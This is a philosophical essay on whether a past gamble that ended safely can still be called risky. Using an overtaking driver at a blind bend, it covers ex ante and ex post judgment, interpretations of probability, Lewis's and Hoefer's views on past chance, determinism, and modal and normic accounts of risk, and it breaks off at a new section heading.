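# Was It Risky If We Survived? Judging Past Gambles Before and After the Outcome Is Known

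## What does it mean to call a past gamble risky?

A gamble is an action that may end badly, taken by someone who cannot be sure of the result. People call gambles risky beforehand, and they still call them risky years later, when the outcome is known. If nothing went wrong, it is unclear what the word still describes, and it is even less clear if nothing could have gone wrong. The problem arises for the first nuclear test in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a motorist who got home safely. Answers draw on the philosophy of probability, epistemology (the study of knowledge and evidence) and ethics.

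A driver behind a slow lorry on a two-lane road overtakes at a bend that hides the road ahead. According to traffic counts for this bend, an oncoming car is in the way one time in twenty. Assume for simplicity that an oncoming car always means a head-on crash that kills the overtaking driver. This time no car comes, and the driver survives. Was overtaking risky?

Most people would call the overtaking risky, but they could mean several things by it. In everyday speech, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), a risk is a situation in which something bad may or may not happen. Some technical fields define risk as the probability of the bad event, which at the bend is 0.05. Others multiply that probability by the severity of the event, so the overtaking carries a risk of 0.05 deaths, counting only the driver. This second usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 study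 of reactor safety and is now standard in many disciplines. In decision theory, a driver who knows the probabilities from traffic counts decides "under risk", while a stranger to the road, who doesn't know them, decides "under uncertainty".

The same entry points out that risk depends on a gap in knowledge about the facts or how they will turn out. Once the driver is home, nothing relevant is unknown. So either the overtaking has stopped being risky, or "it was risky" means something like "it was risky as seen from some earlier position", and we have to specify which one.

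An *ex ante* judgment of a gamble uses only what people knew, or what events had already settled, before the outcome. An *ex post* judgment also uses the result. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal usually gets credit for bringing these Latin terms into economics in the early 1930s, and articles by Bertil Ohlin made them popular in 1937. Jonung and Laidler (2025), in *Hayek-Myrdal Interactions in the Early 1930s*, trace the terms to Myrdal's German translator, Gerhard Mackenroth, who remembered coining them in connection with a distinction in Roman law.

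Whether a judgment is ex ante or ex post depends on what information it uses, not on when someone makes it. A historian writing eighty years later can still judge a gamble ex ante by ignoring how it turned out. The grammar of "it was risky" doesn't show which kind of judgment the speaker means.

### Three ways it "could only have ended well"

People sometimes defend a gamble by saying that it could only have ended well. Somebody might say this about the gamble at the bend in three quite different situations.

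In the open-road case, other cars were using the road that afternoon, and one could have come round the bend at the wrong moment, though none did. The defence looks plainly false here, unless the speaker believes that whatever happens had to happen.

*The closed road.* A landslip has blocked the road two miles ahead. The last car cleared the stretch before the driver arrived, and there are no side roads, so no car could come. The driver knows none of this. The defence is now physically true, but the driver behaved exactly as on the open road and had the same reasons to hold back.

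*The survivors' road.* On this road, a car is coming round the bend one time in twenty. A researcher waits at a café beyond the bend and asks everyone who overtook how it went. Out of 1,000 drivers who overtake, about 950 reach the café, and all of them report a clear road. The other 50 or so are dead. Only survivors can be interviewed, so every interview was bound to report a clear road, but overtaking was still as dangerous as on the open road. How much the 950 reports show about the odds, and whether the drivers can learn anything from having survived, is a separate problem that needs its own methods.

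These are easy to confuse. Someone who says "we were always going to be fine" might have discovered a landslip, or might only have noticed that they survived.

### Four kinds of probability at the bend

"One in twenty" could be a fact about several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) groups the main theories around three concepts: a person's confidence, the support that evidence gives to a claim, and a physical feature of the world. Frequencies belong with the physical theories, but they differ enough from the others at the bend to need separate treatment.

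A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). One traditional way to measure it is by betting. If the driver would buy or sell, for 5 pence, a bet that pays £1 if a car is coming, the driver's credence that a car is coming is 0.05. Credences can be unreasonable. For example, a driver who feels lucky may have a credence of 0.001, even though feeling lucky doesn't affect whether a car is coming.

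*Evidential probability* is how strongly a given body of evidence supports a claim, regardless of who holds the evidence or how they interpret it. If the lucky driver has read the traffic counts, the evidential probability of a car is still about 0.05, and the credence of 0.001 is a mistake. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has stressed that evidential probability also differs from objective chance: a proposed law of nature can be improbable on present evidence while its objective chance of being true is 1. Likewise, a car on the closed road is fairly probable on the driver's evidence but physically impossible. Some philosophers doubt that evidential probabilities exist, and no one has a general method for calculating them. But the figure is hard to dispute for a bend with good traffic counts and no other clues.

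*Objective chance* is probability that is a feature of the world and does not depend on anyone's beliefs. The standard example is radioactive decay. A radium atom has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. One family of theories treats chance as a tendency, or propensity, of a physical set-up, but these theories disagree about whether the tendency belongs to a repeatable kind of situation or to a particular occasion. On the first view, the bend with its usual traffic tends to produce an oncoming car one time in twenty, and a landslip on one afternoon does not change that. On the second view, the tendency to produce a car that afternoon is zero. It is not obvious what the single-occasion chance is on the open road. If the positions and speeds of all the cars in the county already settled whether one would arrive, the chance was either 0 or 1 before the driver pulled out.

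*Long-run frequency* is the proportion of cases of some kind in which the event happens. The figure of one in twenty is a frequency of this sort, and it is the easiest of the four to check. Long-run frequency has two well-known weaknesses. The first concerns single cases. If only one driver ever overtakes at the bend, and gets through, the frequency of crashes is 0 out of 1, so if probability is the same as actual frequency, the manoeuvre was perfectly safe. By the same reasoning, a coin tossed once and landing heads was certain to land heads. The second weakness is that every event belongs to many classes. This overtaking happened on this bend, on a weekday afternoon, and perhaps during a landslip. The crash rates for those classes might be one in twenty, one in fifty and zero, and all three figures would be correct.

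The choice of reference class also causes problems in practice. In work on imposing risk discussed on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek addresses the fact that the "objective" probability of a harm changes enormously with how the person's action is described. He argues that people have a moral duty to describe the risks they impose in a way they could justify to others, and that risks should be judged relative to the evidence. A driver could not escape an accusation by describing the act as "overtaking during a landslip" when nothing available at the time pointed to one. That seems right as a rule for blame, but the landslip can still be relevant to other questions about risk, since an engineer who wants to know why nobody crashed that afternoon would start with it.

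### Whose information counts

Someone who judges a gamble strictly ex ante still has to choose whose position to judge it from. The philosopher Derek Parfit met the same difficulty with the word "wrong" and distinguished several senses of it. An act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the person's beliefs about the facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the facts were as the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe. It is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, illustrates the distinction with a person who snatches a baby's candy for fun and throws it in the dirt, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. The act is selfish but saves the child's life. Overtaking on the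 closed road is somewhat similar, because it was reckless as far as the driver could tell but did no harm.

The risk a driver took in overtaking can be judged by what the driver knew, what the driver could have found out, or everything true at the time. Here, overtaking counts as risky when the probability of a crash is at least one in a hundred, though the exact threshold does not matter. Varying the facts slightly shows that the three standpoints can lead to different verdicts.

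| Situation | What the driver knew | What the driver could have found out | Everything true at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open road; driver knows the traffic counts | 1 in 20: risky | 1 in 20: risky | depends on the traffic (see below) |
| Landslip ten minutes ago; nobody has noticed yet | 1 in 20: risky | 1 in 20: risky | 0: not risky |
| Landslip this morning; local radio reported it, driver had the radio off | 1 in 20: risky | near 0: not risky | 0: not risky |
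| Road reopened an hour ago; radio reported it, driver knows only of the earlier closure | near 0: not risky | 1 in 20: risky | depends on the traffic (see below) |

So "it was risky" can be true in one column and false in the next, even if nobody is mistaken about the road. Two people arguing over the third row might agree on every fact and still contradict each other until they specify what information they are judging the risk by. The last row shows that more information doesn't always make a lucky driver look better, since what the driver knew was reassuring and a little more information would have been alarming. The survivors' road has no row because interviewing only survivors doesn't change what anyone knew at the bend.

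The middle column is the hardest of the three to define, because the driver could in principle have found out almost anything. Parking, walking round the bend and posting a friend there with a flag would have settled the matter, but if that much inquiry is expected, hardly any bend is blind. The standpoint therefore needs a limit on how much inquiry to expect, and that limit is partly a moral judgment. A driver should certainly be expected to glance at the road signs, and perhaps to listen to the local radio, but not to post a friend with a flag.

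The right-hand column has a different problem. It gives a clear answer for the closed road, and ordinary speech seems to support that answer, at least some of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk describes a person who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous. The species is not poisonous, so the person is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning. By the same reasoning, the driver on the closed road was uncertain but ran no risk. But the harmlessness of grass snakes is a standing fact about a species, whereas the comparable facts on the open road are the positions of particular cars at a particular second. If those facts count, and if they settle what comes round the bend, then every overtaking that ended well had a risk of 0 and every one that ended badly had a risk of 1. The same result follows without any physics if "everything true at the time" includes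 the truth that the driver *will* get through. An ex ante judgment from this standpoint would then give the same answers as an ex post one. To keep the two distinct, the standpoint has to include facts like the landslip but exclude the outcome itself, and it is fair to ask what justifies drawing the line there.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The mathematics of "given" is short. The *conditional probability* of A given B is the share of B's probability in which A also holds:

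P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), as long as P(B) is greater than 0.

Bayes' rule follows from this definition and turns a conditional probability round. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence comes in.

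Suppose it is dusk, and the driver sees a glow on the hedge just before pulling out. If a car is coming, its headlights produce such a glow 90% of the time. If none is coming, a nearby farmhouse produces one 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 evenings, a car is coming on 50, and the glow appears on 45 of those. No car is coming on the other 950, and the glow appears on 95 of those. The glow therefore appears on 140 evenings, 45 of them with a car coming, so seeing it raises the probability of a car from 5% to 45/140, or about 32%. A driver who sees the glow and overtakes anyway takes a far worse gamble than the 5% from the traffic counts implies, even if the light turns out to come from the farmhouse.

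Conditional probability also helps with a worry about the word "given". The Philosophers' Magazine essay considers replacing Parfit's many senses of "wrong" with a single sense plus a clause, as in "wrong, given only what she believed". It rejects the idea on the grounds that a limited group of facts never settles what anyone ought to do. For instance, whether a promise is binding depends on whether the person made it freely, and no possible world contains only the promise. Probability does not seem to have this problem. We can work out the probability of a crash given what the driver knew without imagining a world that contains only the driver's knowledge. The calculation still includes the unknown facts, with each possibility weighted by its probability. But those weights depend on prior probabilities, and people with different priors can get different answers from the same evidence.

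With this notation, the ex ante and ex post figures for the open road no longer appear to conflict. The probability of a crash is 0.05 given what the driver knew, and 0 given also that the driver got through. Both statements were true before the driver pulled out and are still true today.

### The sceptic's claim

A sceptic about past risk accepts all this arithmetic but says only the second figure matters now. Since the crash did not happen, the sceptic argues, its probability is zero, and it is meaningless to keep calling the overtaking risky.

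The sceptic's claim that an overtaking that ended safely was not dangerous is stronger than it sounds. People use probabilities between 0 and 1 when they lack information, and they discard the old figure when better information arrives. Nobody who can see that it is dry outside still plans around this morning's 30% chance of rain. Everyone now knows more about the overtaking than the driver did, so it seems perverse to prefer the driver's figure. On this view, the other overtakings don't help either, because they show only that about 50 in every 1,000 drivers crashed, and this driver was not one of them. The sceptic can even grant that the driver was ignorant, foolish or a menace to passengers, since those descriptions apply to the driver rather than to the overtaking.

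The sceptic breaks no mathematical rule either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on probability, a function that assigns 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood satisfies the standard axioms. The entry still rejects it as an adequate interpretation of probability, because probabilities must at least be able to take values in between. A careful sceptic can reply by allowing in-between values for open questions and insisting on 0 or 1 only for closed ones.

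The sceptic has some support from Richard von Mises, who developed one of the main frequency theories of probability. He held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". But if the probability of this one driver's death has no meaning, it is not zero either. The sceptic therefore has to choose between saying that the overtaking was safe and saying that the question of whether it was risky has no answer.

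If every gamble that succeeded had a zero probability of disaster, then every gamble that failed had a disaster probability of 1. A determined sceptic will accept this even for the careful motorist who waits for a straight road and dies when a tree falls on the car.

Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, notes that actuaries treat the past as fixed, but argues that from a scientific perspective history is only one realisation of what might have happened. A sceptic will say that "might have happened" assumes the point in dispute, which is whether an event that is over can still have had a real chance of going the other way.

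## Does a past event keep its chance of having gone otherwise?

"The driver at the bend might have crashed" describes more than somebody's ignorance only if there was an objective chance of a crash. Perhaps such chances disappear once the outcome has occurred. Or perhaps there never was one, because the laws of nature and the positions of the cars had already determined what would happen. Suppose for now that the traffic is as chancy as radioactive decay, and that when the driver pulled out at four o'clock the chance of getting through was 19 in 20.

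### How chance guides belief

Most of the discussion starts from the American philosopher David Lewis, who asked how confident someone should be about a coin toss in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Someone who is sure that a coin due to be tossed at noon has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident of heads. If they learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but somehow stay sure that the chance is 50%, they should still be 50% confident, because the earlier tosses are relevant to the next one only as evidence about its chance. If a fairly reliable witness reports that afternoon that the noon toss came up heads, their confidence should be close to 100%, even if they are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%.

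Lewis turned these answers into a rule, the *Principal Principle*. Let A be a claim about an outcome, and let X be the claim that the chance of A at time t is x. Let C stand for the degrees of belief that a reasonable person would start out with, before any evidence. Then

C(A | X and E) = x,

as long as E is compatible with X and is *admissible* at t. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on the outcome's chance. The record of 86 heads is admissible before noon, and the witness's report is not. Lewis offered no full definition of admissibility, but he named two sorts of information that generally qualify. One is information about how chances depend on what has happened. The other, which causes all the trouble below, is information about history up to t.

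### The labyrinth

Lewis thought that chances, as we ordinarily understand them, change over time. In his example, a walker enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork to choose a turn. The walker starts with a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. After some bad turns, the chance is down to 26% by 11:30. Luckier turns then raise it to 78% by 11:45. The walker reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance of reaching it by noon is 100%.

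For Lewis, then, an event's chance is always its chance at a particular time. This can be pictured as a tree, an image Barry Loewer also uses in *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance*. The past is a single trunk, the possible futures branch off from the present, and each branch has a chance as of the fork where it starts. As time passes, the branches that did not become actual drop away. The new chance of an event equals its old chance conditional on everything that has happened in the meantime. At the bend, the chance of a crash is therefore 0.05 at four o'clock and 0 a minute later, and the two figures are related in the same way as the ex ante and ex post probabilities for the open road.

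Lewis also had an argument that past events *must* have trivial chances, meaning chances of exactly 0 or exactly 1. Let A be the claim that the driver got through at four o'clock, and let X be the claim that at five o'clock the chance of A is x. Apply the Principal Principle with five o'clock as the time. By then A is a piece of history, and history is admissible, so A itself can serve as the evidence E:

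C(A | X and A) = x.

But the probability of A, given A and anything compatible with it, is 1. Therefore

1 = C(A | X and A) = x.

As Lewis put it, "What's past is no longer chancy." If X implies that the chance of A at five o'clock is anything less than 1, such as 0.95, then X contradicts A. Since the driver did get through, the chance at five o'clock that the driver crashed is 0.

### What does not follow

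In the derivation, x is the chance at five o'clock, not the chance at four. The result therefore doesn't establish what the chance was at four, though it may seem to support the sceptic, who held that an overtaking that ended safely has a zero probability of disaster. The chance of getting through can be 1 now and have been 19 in 20 when the driver pulled out, and a believer in dated chances will normally assert both. Because the second claim is about four o'clock, no later event can make it false.

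Lewis explained why people tend to leave out the time when they state a chance. Before, during or after the walk, someone might say that the walker's chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42%, meaning the chance at 11:00, when the walk begins. If "it was risky" is a remark about chance, it presumably likewise refers to the moment when the driver pulled out.

Antony Eagle (2012), in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, compares "the chance" to "the prime minister", since both phrases refer to different things at different times. He also points out that scientists still need the earlier chances, because without them no result could be used to test a claim about chances. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in a row. The chance of that run is now 1, whether or not the coin is fair. The run is still good evidence against fairness, because a fair coin had only a 1 in 512 chance of producing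 it.

The sceptic was right that once we can see the sky, we shouldn't plan today around this morning's forecast. But that point is about planning, and someone who asks whether the overtaking was risky is judging a past action.

### Hoefer's objection

Carl Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, accepts the Principal Principle but thinks that Lewis misapplied it. On Lewis's definition, evidence is admissible only if it bears on the outcome by way of the chance. "The driver got through" bears directly on whether the driver got through, so it is inadmissible. The principle therefore doesn't apply to someone who knows the result, and the derivation fails at the step that uses A as evidence.

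Hoefer holds instead that chances have no dates. In his example, a coin toss at noon yesterday belongs to a kind of event with two possible outcomes, each with a definite chance. The chance of heads was ½ and is still ½ today, even though Hoefer knows that the coin landed tails. He attributes the difference between past and future to our information, since people know the results of many past chance events but hardly any future ones. If a reliable crystal ball showed that tomorrow's toss will land heads, people would believe it will land heads even though the chance of heads would still be ½.

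In Hoefer's best example, he tosses a fair coin, writes the result on a slip of paper, and offers a bet on it the next day. A person who believes the coin was fair should be 50% confident of heads and can reasonably take either side, but would be foolish to let Hoefer choose, since he knows the result. Hoefer explains the 50% by saying that the chance of heads is still ½ and the person has no inadmissible evidence. Lewis gets the same answer with an extra step. He holds that the chance is now either 1 or 0, and the person does not know which. His rule for people who are unsure of a chance is to average the possible values, weighting each by how likely they think it is: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5. Hoefer suggests skipping this step, but since both methods give 0.5, the bet cannot show which of the two is right about chance.

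Lewis and Hoefer would both say that the chance of a crash was one in twenty, and Hoefer would add that it still is. This difference matters little to the question of past risk, because the sceptic needs the chance never to have been one in twenty, and neither view supports that.

### Eagle's diagnosis

Eagle doubts that anyone can settle the matter by arguing about admissibility. On Lewis's behalf, he replies to Hoefer that news of a past outcome *is* news about its chance, namely that the chance is now 1 or 0, so the news does work by way of the chance after all. But that reply persuades only people who already believe that past chances are trivial, because whether they count history as admissible depends on that belief. We have no independent way to tell whether it is admissible. Eagle seems right about this, which means that Lewis's derivation, though valid, gives Hoefer no reason to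 change his mind.

Eagle nevertheless agrees with Lewis's conclusion, and he argues for it in two other ways.

Eagle begins with two weather forecasters, Alice and Bob, who are both 50% confident of sunshine tomorrow. Alice knows that the chance is 50%, but Bob knows nothing about the chance. Both then learn that the last ten days were sunny. Bob should become much more confident of sunshine, while Alice should stay at 50%, even though past weather affects tomorrow's weather. Eagle's explanation, which builds on work by the philosopher James Joyce, is that the chance already reflects every cause that has operated so far, whether or not Alice has heard of it. He argues that it must then also reflect outcomes that have already occurred, which makes their chance 1.

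That last step is the weakest. Eagle says that an outcome is obviously relevant to itself, but he was talking about causal relevance, and the driver's getting through did not cause itself. He is more convincing when he says that past outcomes are nearly always among the causes of something still undecided. The driver's safe arrival, for example, affects what happens at home that evening. A chance that reflects the causes of this evening's events will therefore reflect the safe arrival too.

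Eagle's other argument comes from the word "can". He holds that something has some chance of happening exactly when it can happen, which is why "it can happen, but it has no chance of happening" sounds so bad. "Can this coin land heads yesterday?" is barely English. Since nothing can now happen yesterday except what did happen, nothing else has any chance of having happened. Eagle separates this from "*Could* this coin *have* landed heads yesterday?", an ordinary question to which the answer is often yes. The sceptic confuses the two. The driver cannot now have a crash at four o'clock yesterday, but it does not follow that the driver could not have crashed.

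Hoefer suspected that chances at particular times make sense only if the present really moves, turning an open future into a fixed past. Eagle thinks a moving present is unnecessary. A vase may be fragile on Monday and in pieces on Tuesday, and we can say so without a theory of time. On his account, the past is no longer chancy because nothing that happens now can affect it.

If that is the reason, there could be exceptions. Eagle imagines someone who tosses a fair coin while stepping into a time machine bound for the distant past. The coin will land long ago, yet it can land either way, and each result has a chance of ½. Lewis had left room for such cases by saying only that historical information is admissible "as a rule", since the past might contain time travellers, or seers who knew what chance would bring. So the meaning of "chance" doesn't rule out chances for past events. Eagle thinks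 there are none in our world, assuming that later events never cause earlier ones here, which is reasonable though not quite certain. Huw Price has proposed an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which they sometimes do. If Price is right, some past outcomes in our world are still a matter of chance, but this would be little help with ordinary questions, such as a driver's question about the traffic.

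### If everything was settled in advance

So far we have assumed that the traffic was a matter of chance. A world is *deterministic* if its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If our world is deterministic, its state that morning and the laws of nature already fixed whether a car would come round the bend at four.

Lewis's theory has a drastic consequence here. He restated the Principal Principle as

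chance of A at t = C(A | H and T),

where H is the complete history of the world up to t and T is the complete truth about how chances depend on history. H leaves nothing out. It includes every detail of the set-up, however hard to discover, and "anything nearby that might somehow intervene". In a deterministic world, H and the laws together either guarantee the crash or rule it out, so the chance of a crash is 1 or 0 at every moment, before as well as after. Lewis accepted this. Asked how chance could be reconciled with determinism, he replied in a later postscript, which Loewer quotes, that "it can't be done". Jonathan Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, defends the same position. Chance has a role to play in connection with belief, possibility, time, causation and the laws of nature, and he argues that in a deterministic world only 0s and 1s could play it.

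On this view, the answer given in the previous pages is false. If the world is deterministic and the driver got through, the chance of a crash at four o'clock was 0, not one in twenty.

Physicists have not settled whether our world is like this. In the GRW version of quantum mechanics, the state of a physical system has some chance of collapsing suddenly at every moment, and no law fixes when it will. Bohmian mechanics, another version, is deterministic. But the bend is a problem for Lewis even if GRW is true. A car that will meet the driver head-on within seconds is already on the road at four o'clock, perhaps two hundred metres away, and its position is part of H. The chance at four o'clock of a crash is therefore close to 0 or close to 1. If the chance in Lewis's sense was ever one in twenty, it was probably early that morning, before most of the county's motorists had set out.

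Determinism only partly vindicates the sceptic. It implies that yesterday's driver had zero chance of crashing, but it also makes the chance 0 or 1 for gambles that nobody has taken yet, such as tomorrow's drive. The careful sceptic wanted 0 or 1 only for closed questions and in-between values for open ones, and that distinction doesn't hold under determinism. Someone who still wants to warn tomorrow's driver must mean something other than objective chance by "risky", most likely the evidential probability of 0.05, which was the same for yesterday's driver.

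### Chance relative to available evidence

Toby Handfield and Wilson (2014), in *Chance and Context*, think that Lewis and Schaffer's mistake comes earlier, in assuming that an event can have only one chance at a time. Handfield and Wilson call this assumption the *Chance Exclusion Principle*. Under this principle, if "the chance of a crash is x" is true at some time, no statement that gives the crash a different chance is true at that time. So if the laws and the complete history yield a chance of 0, the chance cannot also be one in twenty.

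They reject the principle because accepting it would mean giving up other claims about chance. A poker player who puts the chance of a winning hand at one half would be mistaken if physics turned out to be deterministic, and would need good reason to believe it isn't before she could properly make the claim. The probabilities of statistical mechanics, which explain why heat flows from hot to cold, would not be chances if the molecules obeyed deterministic laws. And if theories like these were useful only in a chancy world, their success would be strong evidence that our world is chancy, but nobody believes their success shows this.

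They change H from the complete history to an *evidence base*, which contains only the facts that people in a given context could know. In poker, the evidence base includes the cards that the rules allow a player to see, but not the order of the deck, even though the shuffle has already fixed it. Each context still has only one correct figure for the chance of winning, but that figure can differ between contexts. An honest gambler can truly say that his chance of winning is one half, while a cheat who has seen the deck can truly say that the honest gambler has no chance.

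Schaffer objects that figures like the honest gambler's would lead people to endorse bets they know will lose. Handfield and Wilson reply that if you take the chance based on the coarser evidence and condition it on the finer details, you get the chance based on the finer evidence. A gambler who learns the order of the deck therefore has to update on it and stop using the old figure. Similarly, someone at the bend who starts with one in twenty and then hears about a landslip has to move to 0.

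Handfield and Wilson also answer a familiar argument, which applies to the bend as follows. Suppose the chance that the driver crashed is one in twenty. If the driver crashed, the chance of a crash is 1, and if the driver got through, it is 0. Either way, it is not one in twenty. Handfield and Wilson reply that the context changes partway through the argument. "One in twenty" is true in a context where the result is unavailable, but supposing that the driver got through treats the result as available information. They add that moving into a context with more information is much easier than moving back out, which may be why "one in twenty" starts to sound wrong as soon as the driver is home.

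It is less clear whether people talk this way about the past. Handfield and Wilson describe a football fan who gave St Kilda a ½ chance of winning before the match. The match is now over, but the fan hasn't heard the score. They suspect that in many contexts most speakers would accept that the fan can still correctly say the chance of a St Kilda win is ½, but they leave that to empirical research.

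Some of the difficulties Eagle raises concern an earlier version of the idea, from a 2012 book by Handfield. In that version, the chance of an event is the degree of belief recommended by the best advice we can identify, given the available information. If a crystal ball reveals that a fair coin will land heads, the best degree of belief in heads is close to 1, but the chance of heads is still ½. In another case, someone knows that the best degree of belief in some claim is either 0 or 1 but has no idea which. This person should be 50% confident, even though they know that the chance is not 50%. Hoefer's slip of paper is such a case if Lewis and Eagle are right about the past.

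The most damaging objection seems to be about poker. A player who seized the deck and looked through it would break the rules of poker, but not the rules of inquiry, and would learn the order of the cards. The players *could* therefore know the order, and once anybody mentions this, the one-half chance of winning disappears. The bend has the same problem, since a friend with a flag could have seen whether the road was clear. "What people could know" is close to "what the driver could have found out", and it needs the same limit on how much inquiry to expect. That limit is reasonable in a judgment about blame but odder in an account of *objective* chance, and a follower of Schaffer could fairly say that Handfield and Wilson have described evidential probability under another name.

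Eagle, however, disagrees with Schaffer. He too thinks that talk of chance depends on context, so even a deterministic world can contain chances between 0 and 1. But he ties the context to what can happen rather than to what people can know.

Others have tried to find deterministic chances without relying on knowledge. Luke Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, argues that sciences such as genetics have probabilistic laws even in a deterministic world, and that the probabilities in these laws meet all the requirements for chances. *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance* (2015) keeps most of Lewis's theory but no longer ties chances to particular times. Dmitri Gallow builds on the older method of arbitrary functions. A tiny difference in how hard the croupier spins a roulette wheel can change the result from red to black, so almost any smooth spread of spin speeds gives black a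 probability of about ½. Gallow takes the spread from reasonable initial degrees of belief.

The same technique might work at the bend. If a dangerously placed car is there one time in twenty, and the driver could easily have arrived a few seconds earlier or later, then almost any smooth spread of arrival times gives a crash probability of about 0.05. On the closed road, none of those arrival times ends in a crash, so the probability is 0. This would be a principled way to take account of the landslip without also taking account of the exact position of every car. But the result depends on how wide the spread is, because if it includes times before the landslip, some of them end in a crash.

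### The closed road

On the closed road, an unnoticed landslip had already stopped the traffic. What can someone say about the risk once the driver is home and people know about the landslip?

If physics leaves some things to chance, Lewis's answer resembles the labyrinth case. Suppose that at noon there was a 1 in 100 chance of a landslip before four, and that without one the chance of a crash was 1 in 20. Then the chance at noon that an overtaking at four would end in a crash was 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.0495. The landslip at ten to four reduced that chance to 0. We can say that the driver had been in danger of crashing earlier that afternoon, but not when pulling out. In a deterministic world, Lewis and Schaffer would deny even the earlier danger, because the landslip was certain to come.

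Hoefer attaches chances to kinds of set-up, so a speaker has to choose how to describe the situation. For example, overtaking at this bend has a one in twenty chance of a crash, but overtaking there while a landslip has closed the road has none. Both statements are always true, and anyone who knows about the landslip should be guided by the second.

Eagle's two arguments give slightly different results. In one, the chance of a car coming depends on every cause so far, including the landslip, so it is 0 whether or not anyone has noticed the landslip. The other, his argument from "can", depends more on what the speakers have in mind. He describes Smith, who is rich and gravely ill and can certainly improve his children's finances. Once his will turns up and leaves everything to an animal shelter, people will say that he can't. Similarly, someone at the bend might truly have said "a car can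 come", meaning that nothing then under consideration ruled it out, and an engineer might truly say the next day that no car could have come.

| View | Open road, driver got through | Closed road, landslip now known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis, if the traffic was chancy | "The chance of a crash was 1 in 20. Now it is 0." | "The chance was already 0 at four, though not at noon." |
| Lewis and Schaffer, if the world is deterministic | "The chance was 0 all along, but nobody could tell." | "The chance was 0 all along, but nobody could tell." |
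| Hoefer | "The chance was 1 in 20 and still is." | "It is 1 in 20 for this bend, and 0 for this bend during a closure." |
| Eagle | "The chance was 1 in 20. Now there is none." | "With the road blocked, it couldn't have happened." |
| Handfield and Wilson | "It was 1 in 20 on what people at the bend could know." | "It was 1 in 20 for the driver, and 0 for anyone who could know of the landslip." |

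In the open-road column, a speaker can say that the chance of a crash was one in twenty unless determinism, as Lewis and Schaffer understand it, rules that out. In the closed-road column, a speaker who knows about the landslip can say that the driver was running a one in twenty risk at four o'clock only by appealing to the evidence the driver had or to what usually happens at that bend. Even so, a crash had been possible earlier that day. In other cases, possibly including the Trinity test of 1945, the laws of nature ruled out the disaster, so there was no earlier time when its chance was higher.

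## Does risk depend on how likely disaster was or on how close it came?

Suppose the driver at the bend later learns that a lorry came round it just after the car had pulled back into its own lane. The estimate from the traffic counts is still one in twenty, but many people would now call the overtaking riskier than they had thought. They may think a crash was more probable than the estimate implies, or they may mean that one nearly happened, because the driver would have hit the lorry if the trip had started a few seconds later.

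This second idea of risk doesn't need objective chances, so it avoids the problem that determinism raises for them. Even if the chance of a crash was always 0, we can still ask how different things would have had to be for the driver to crash.

### Probability, closeness and normality

On the *probabilistic account*, the risk of a bad event is its probability given some body of evidence. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, treat this as the orthodox view. They think every judgment of risk involves a body of evidence, usually the speaker's own if none is mentioned. When someone who knows the outcome says "it was risky", the relevant evidence has to be earlier evidence, most naturally the driver's.

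On the *modal account*, the risk of an event depends on how easily it could have happened. Its main defender, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, ranks *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been, by how similar they are to the actual world. One event is riskier than another if it happens in a world more similar to ours than any in which the other happens. Pritchard (2022), in *In defence of the modal account of legal risk*, imagines a lottery that everyone has to enter and whose winner dies horribly. Each player will almost certainly survive, but he considers every player to be at high risk because only a few coloured balls need to fall differently for any given player to die. He thinks the account also explains the value of backups. If a nuclear power station has one safety system that rarely fails, a disaster is improbable but could still happen easily. With a second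 system that takes over when the first one fails, the disaster happens only in worlds less similar to ours.

Ebert and colleagues propose a third account, the *normic account*, on which risk depends on how normal the bad event would be, given the evidence. An event is abnormal in their sense if it would need a special explanation, which is different from being rare. If a car doesn't start when the driver turns the key, there must be some such explanation, such as a dead battery. If the numbers 14, 6, 32, 20, 12 and 41 come up in a lottery, there needn't be one, even though that result was very unlikely, because some set of numbers had to come up. The more explanation an event would need, the lower its normic risk.

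The modal and normic accounts can disagree when someone's evidence is misleading. O'Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, describe a lactose-intolerant person who eats a cheese sandwich without realising that it is made with vegan, lactose-free cheese. On the normic account, this person is at high risk of a stomach ache, because a stomach ache would need no special explanation given their evidence. On the modal account, the risk is low. In the closed road example, the landslip plays the same role as the vegan cheese.

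All three accounts allow that a gamble that ended well was risky, but they disagree about which ones were.

### Pritchard's two bombs

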